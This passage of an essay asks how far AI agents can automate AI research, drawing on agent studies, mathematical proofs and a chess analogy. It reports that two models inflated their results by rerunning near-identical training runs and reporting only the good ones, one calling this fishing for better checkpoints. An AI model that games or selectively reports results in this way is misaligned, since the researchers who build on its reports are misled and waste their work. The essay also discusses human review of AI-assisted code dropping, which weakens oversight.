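The agents failed at judging what to do. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One agent set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches and settled on one after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every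 draft it saw, so it is unclear whether it would have recognised a good one, or whether AI is better at judging research than at doing it.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Even so, the rejections weren't borderline, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a narrower job. Each had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models hadn't seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Allowing for that, it achieved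 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting good ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance moves a score by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the new method does nothing. A researcher who built on such a result would waste her next experiment, so she has to check everything, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

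The problem persists with newer models. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in training. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

These failures are compatible with METR's finding because Anthropic's researchers don't have to hand over a whole project. They can choose the question, let agents do the engineering, and throw away bad results. A job done 1.67 times as fast takes 60 percent of the old time, so AI must help with at least 40 percent of the work, even if it does its part instantly. Engineering plausibly makes up that much of AI research. METR also had data on unreleased models, which may be better than the ones in these tests.

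In their essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect quick progress where a computer can check the result, such as making AI systems run more efficiently. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, because slower parts of the work would hold back the rest. They may be right, but efficiency gains are unusually easy to reinvest. If a laboratory halves the computing time an experiment needs, it can run twice as many experiments on the same computers, and some of those may address the harder questions.

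Nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily raising scores that a computer can check. Epoch AI has begun to investigate by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings every year would show whether the human part is shrinking. But ratings alone aren't enough, because a five-minute task would count as much as a five-week one.

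### Who did the mathematics?

Two recent results in mathematics show how small the human role can become. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s, but it was so long and relied on so much other work that nobody had written all of it in a form a computer could check. In 2026, one researcher at Anthropic directed dozens of AI agents that wrote such a version in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

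The researcher in this case was more like a manager than a person with a notebook. They could not have read everything the agents wrote in that time, and didn't need to, because a proof checker tests every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. On a ship's bridge, by contrast, people catch one another's errors only if they happen to notice them. A proof checker still leaves people one important thing to check, which is whether the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem or only resembles it.

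In the other case, a model found the central idea. When you spin a globe, most points move, but the line through the poles is carried onto itself. Mathematicians call such a line, or a larger part of a space that an operation maps into itself, an invariant subspace. For decades they had asked whether operations on a space with infinitely many dimensions always have something like the globe's axis. More precisely, they asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

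In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

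| Case | Who posed the question | Who found the main argument | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher asks an assistant for help | The researcher | Mostly the researcher | The researcher |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Mathematicians, centuries ago | Mathematicians, by the 1990s | A proof checker |
| Invariant subspace problem | Mathematicians, decades ago | An AI model | Researchers and proof checkers |

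When Anthropic's researchers used a model to work on the invariant subspace problem, the model did what people usually call solving a problem. We could still say that the researchers solved it with a very good tool. But if a colleague had found the argument and the researchers had only confirmed it, we wouldn't say that they had extended their minds with the colleague.

AI can settle a famous open problem and still write papers that deserve 1 out of 6. One difference is that the mathematical question had an exact meaning and a proof is either valid or not, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Another is that the model behind the mathematical result was newer and unreleased. We can't tell how much each difference explains, but the newer model would be the more worrying explanation for anyone who expects people to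 keep the job of judging.

Neither proof made an AI model better, so neither is an example of a loop. They matter here because the argument for a limit on tool users rests on the assumption that a human brain finds the idea, and in at least one hard case a human brain didn't.

### What happened to human-plus-computer chess

Chess players have already been through something similar. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), former world champion Garry Kasparov describes a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. He thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating.

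The most famous evidence for human-computer teams is a 2005 online chess tournament that people and computers could enter in any combination. Teams of people and computers did better than even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines can matter more than skill at chess.

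That is a lot to conclude from one tournament. The winners may well have been good at choosing which positions to examine and at comparing the computers' suggestions, as Kasparov says. But three computers can also examine more positions than one, and nobody tested whether the amateurs would still have won if the other teams had also had three.

Chess programs have become far stronger since 2005. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. This is consistent with the common view that people no longer add much to the programs' play, but it doesn't prove that they add nothing, because even good judgement can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

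A person can go from helping a computer program to hindering it when the program improves, even if her own skill stays the same. Suppose a player overrules her computer ten times, and each good decision helps as much as each bad one hurts. If she is right six times, the team comes out two moves ahead. With a much better program, she might be right only three times, which would put the team four moves behind. She would then do best to accept whatever the computer suggests.

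Chess is a poor guide to when this might happen in research, because its rules and aim never change, while researchers have to decide what is worth finding out. Chess players also weren't improving their programs. But chess shows that a period when people and machines do best together need not last, and that anyone who argues from complementarity has to explain why the machine will stay bad at the person's part.

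### When the tool is what people are improving

People at an AI company are trying to improve an AI model that also does some of the improving. By contrast, a notebook changes only when somebody writes in it, and a compiler can translate its successor's code, but somebody has to think of the changes. Kirgis and colleagues mention that in July 2026 OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

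It still makes sense to think of most users as people with a tool. In Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, for example, consultants lost their extra ability at data science when they lost access to ChatGPT. The same is true of developers who sell customer-support software, who get faster when somebody else releases a better model but whose own work does little to speed up the development of the next one.

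It also describes part of what happens at an AI company. Researchers there choose most of the questions and can reject the agents' output. Work that only the researchers can do limits the speed of the rest.

But the tool-user model treats that human share as roughly fixed, and in an AI company each new model may reduce it. Take a project that once took people 100 hours, and suppose that AI does its own part in almost no time. If people still have to do 60 hours of the work, the project goes 1.67 times as fast. Now let each new model take over another ten hours:

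| Hours left for people | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1.67 times |
| 50 | 2.0 times |
| 40 | 2.5 times |
| 30 | 3.3 times |
| 20 | 5 times |
| 10 | 10 times |

Each model takes over the same amount of work but adds more speed than the last. A better hammer can't do this for a blacksmith, because the blacksmith still has to decide what to make.

The table is optimistic in two ways. Its later rows require AI to take over judgement, where the agents failed, as well as engineering. It also leaves out any new work that AI creates for people. If each model saved people ten hours of work but added five hours of checking, their hours would fall from 60 to 55 and then 50, and the gains would come much more slowly.

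People can skip the extra checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often a second person reviewed changes in open-source projects for AI research. For changes with no sign of AI help, the rate was about 80 percent, the same as before agents existed. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI help, though that gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor a set weight. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent.

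A laboratory that stops checking may speed up for a while, but it will build on any bad changes it misses, like the toolmaker who can no longer spot bad suggestions. The risk is greater for an AI company than for a company that sells customer-support software, because a flaw in a model can affect the model's work on its successor.

All this makes it hard to say who has become the upgraded improver, but the best candidate is the company, with its researchers, models and computers together. Individual researchers' unaided ability has probably not changed much, and the models alone aren't yet good enough, at least at open-ended research. On METR's estimate, the pace would fall from about 2 to 1.2 or less without the models, and agents left without people would abandon their best ideas within hours. Distributed cognition suits this case better than the picture of a mind with a tool, because it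 doesn't assume that a person is at the centre.

That could change with the next few models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer ones, including Fable 5 and Opus 5. If agents working alone start writing papers that the original researchers would accept, removing the people will matter less, and the models themselves will become a candidate for the upgraded improver.
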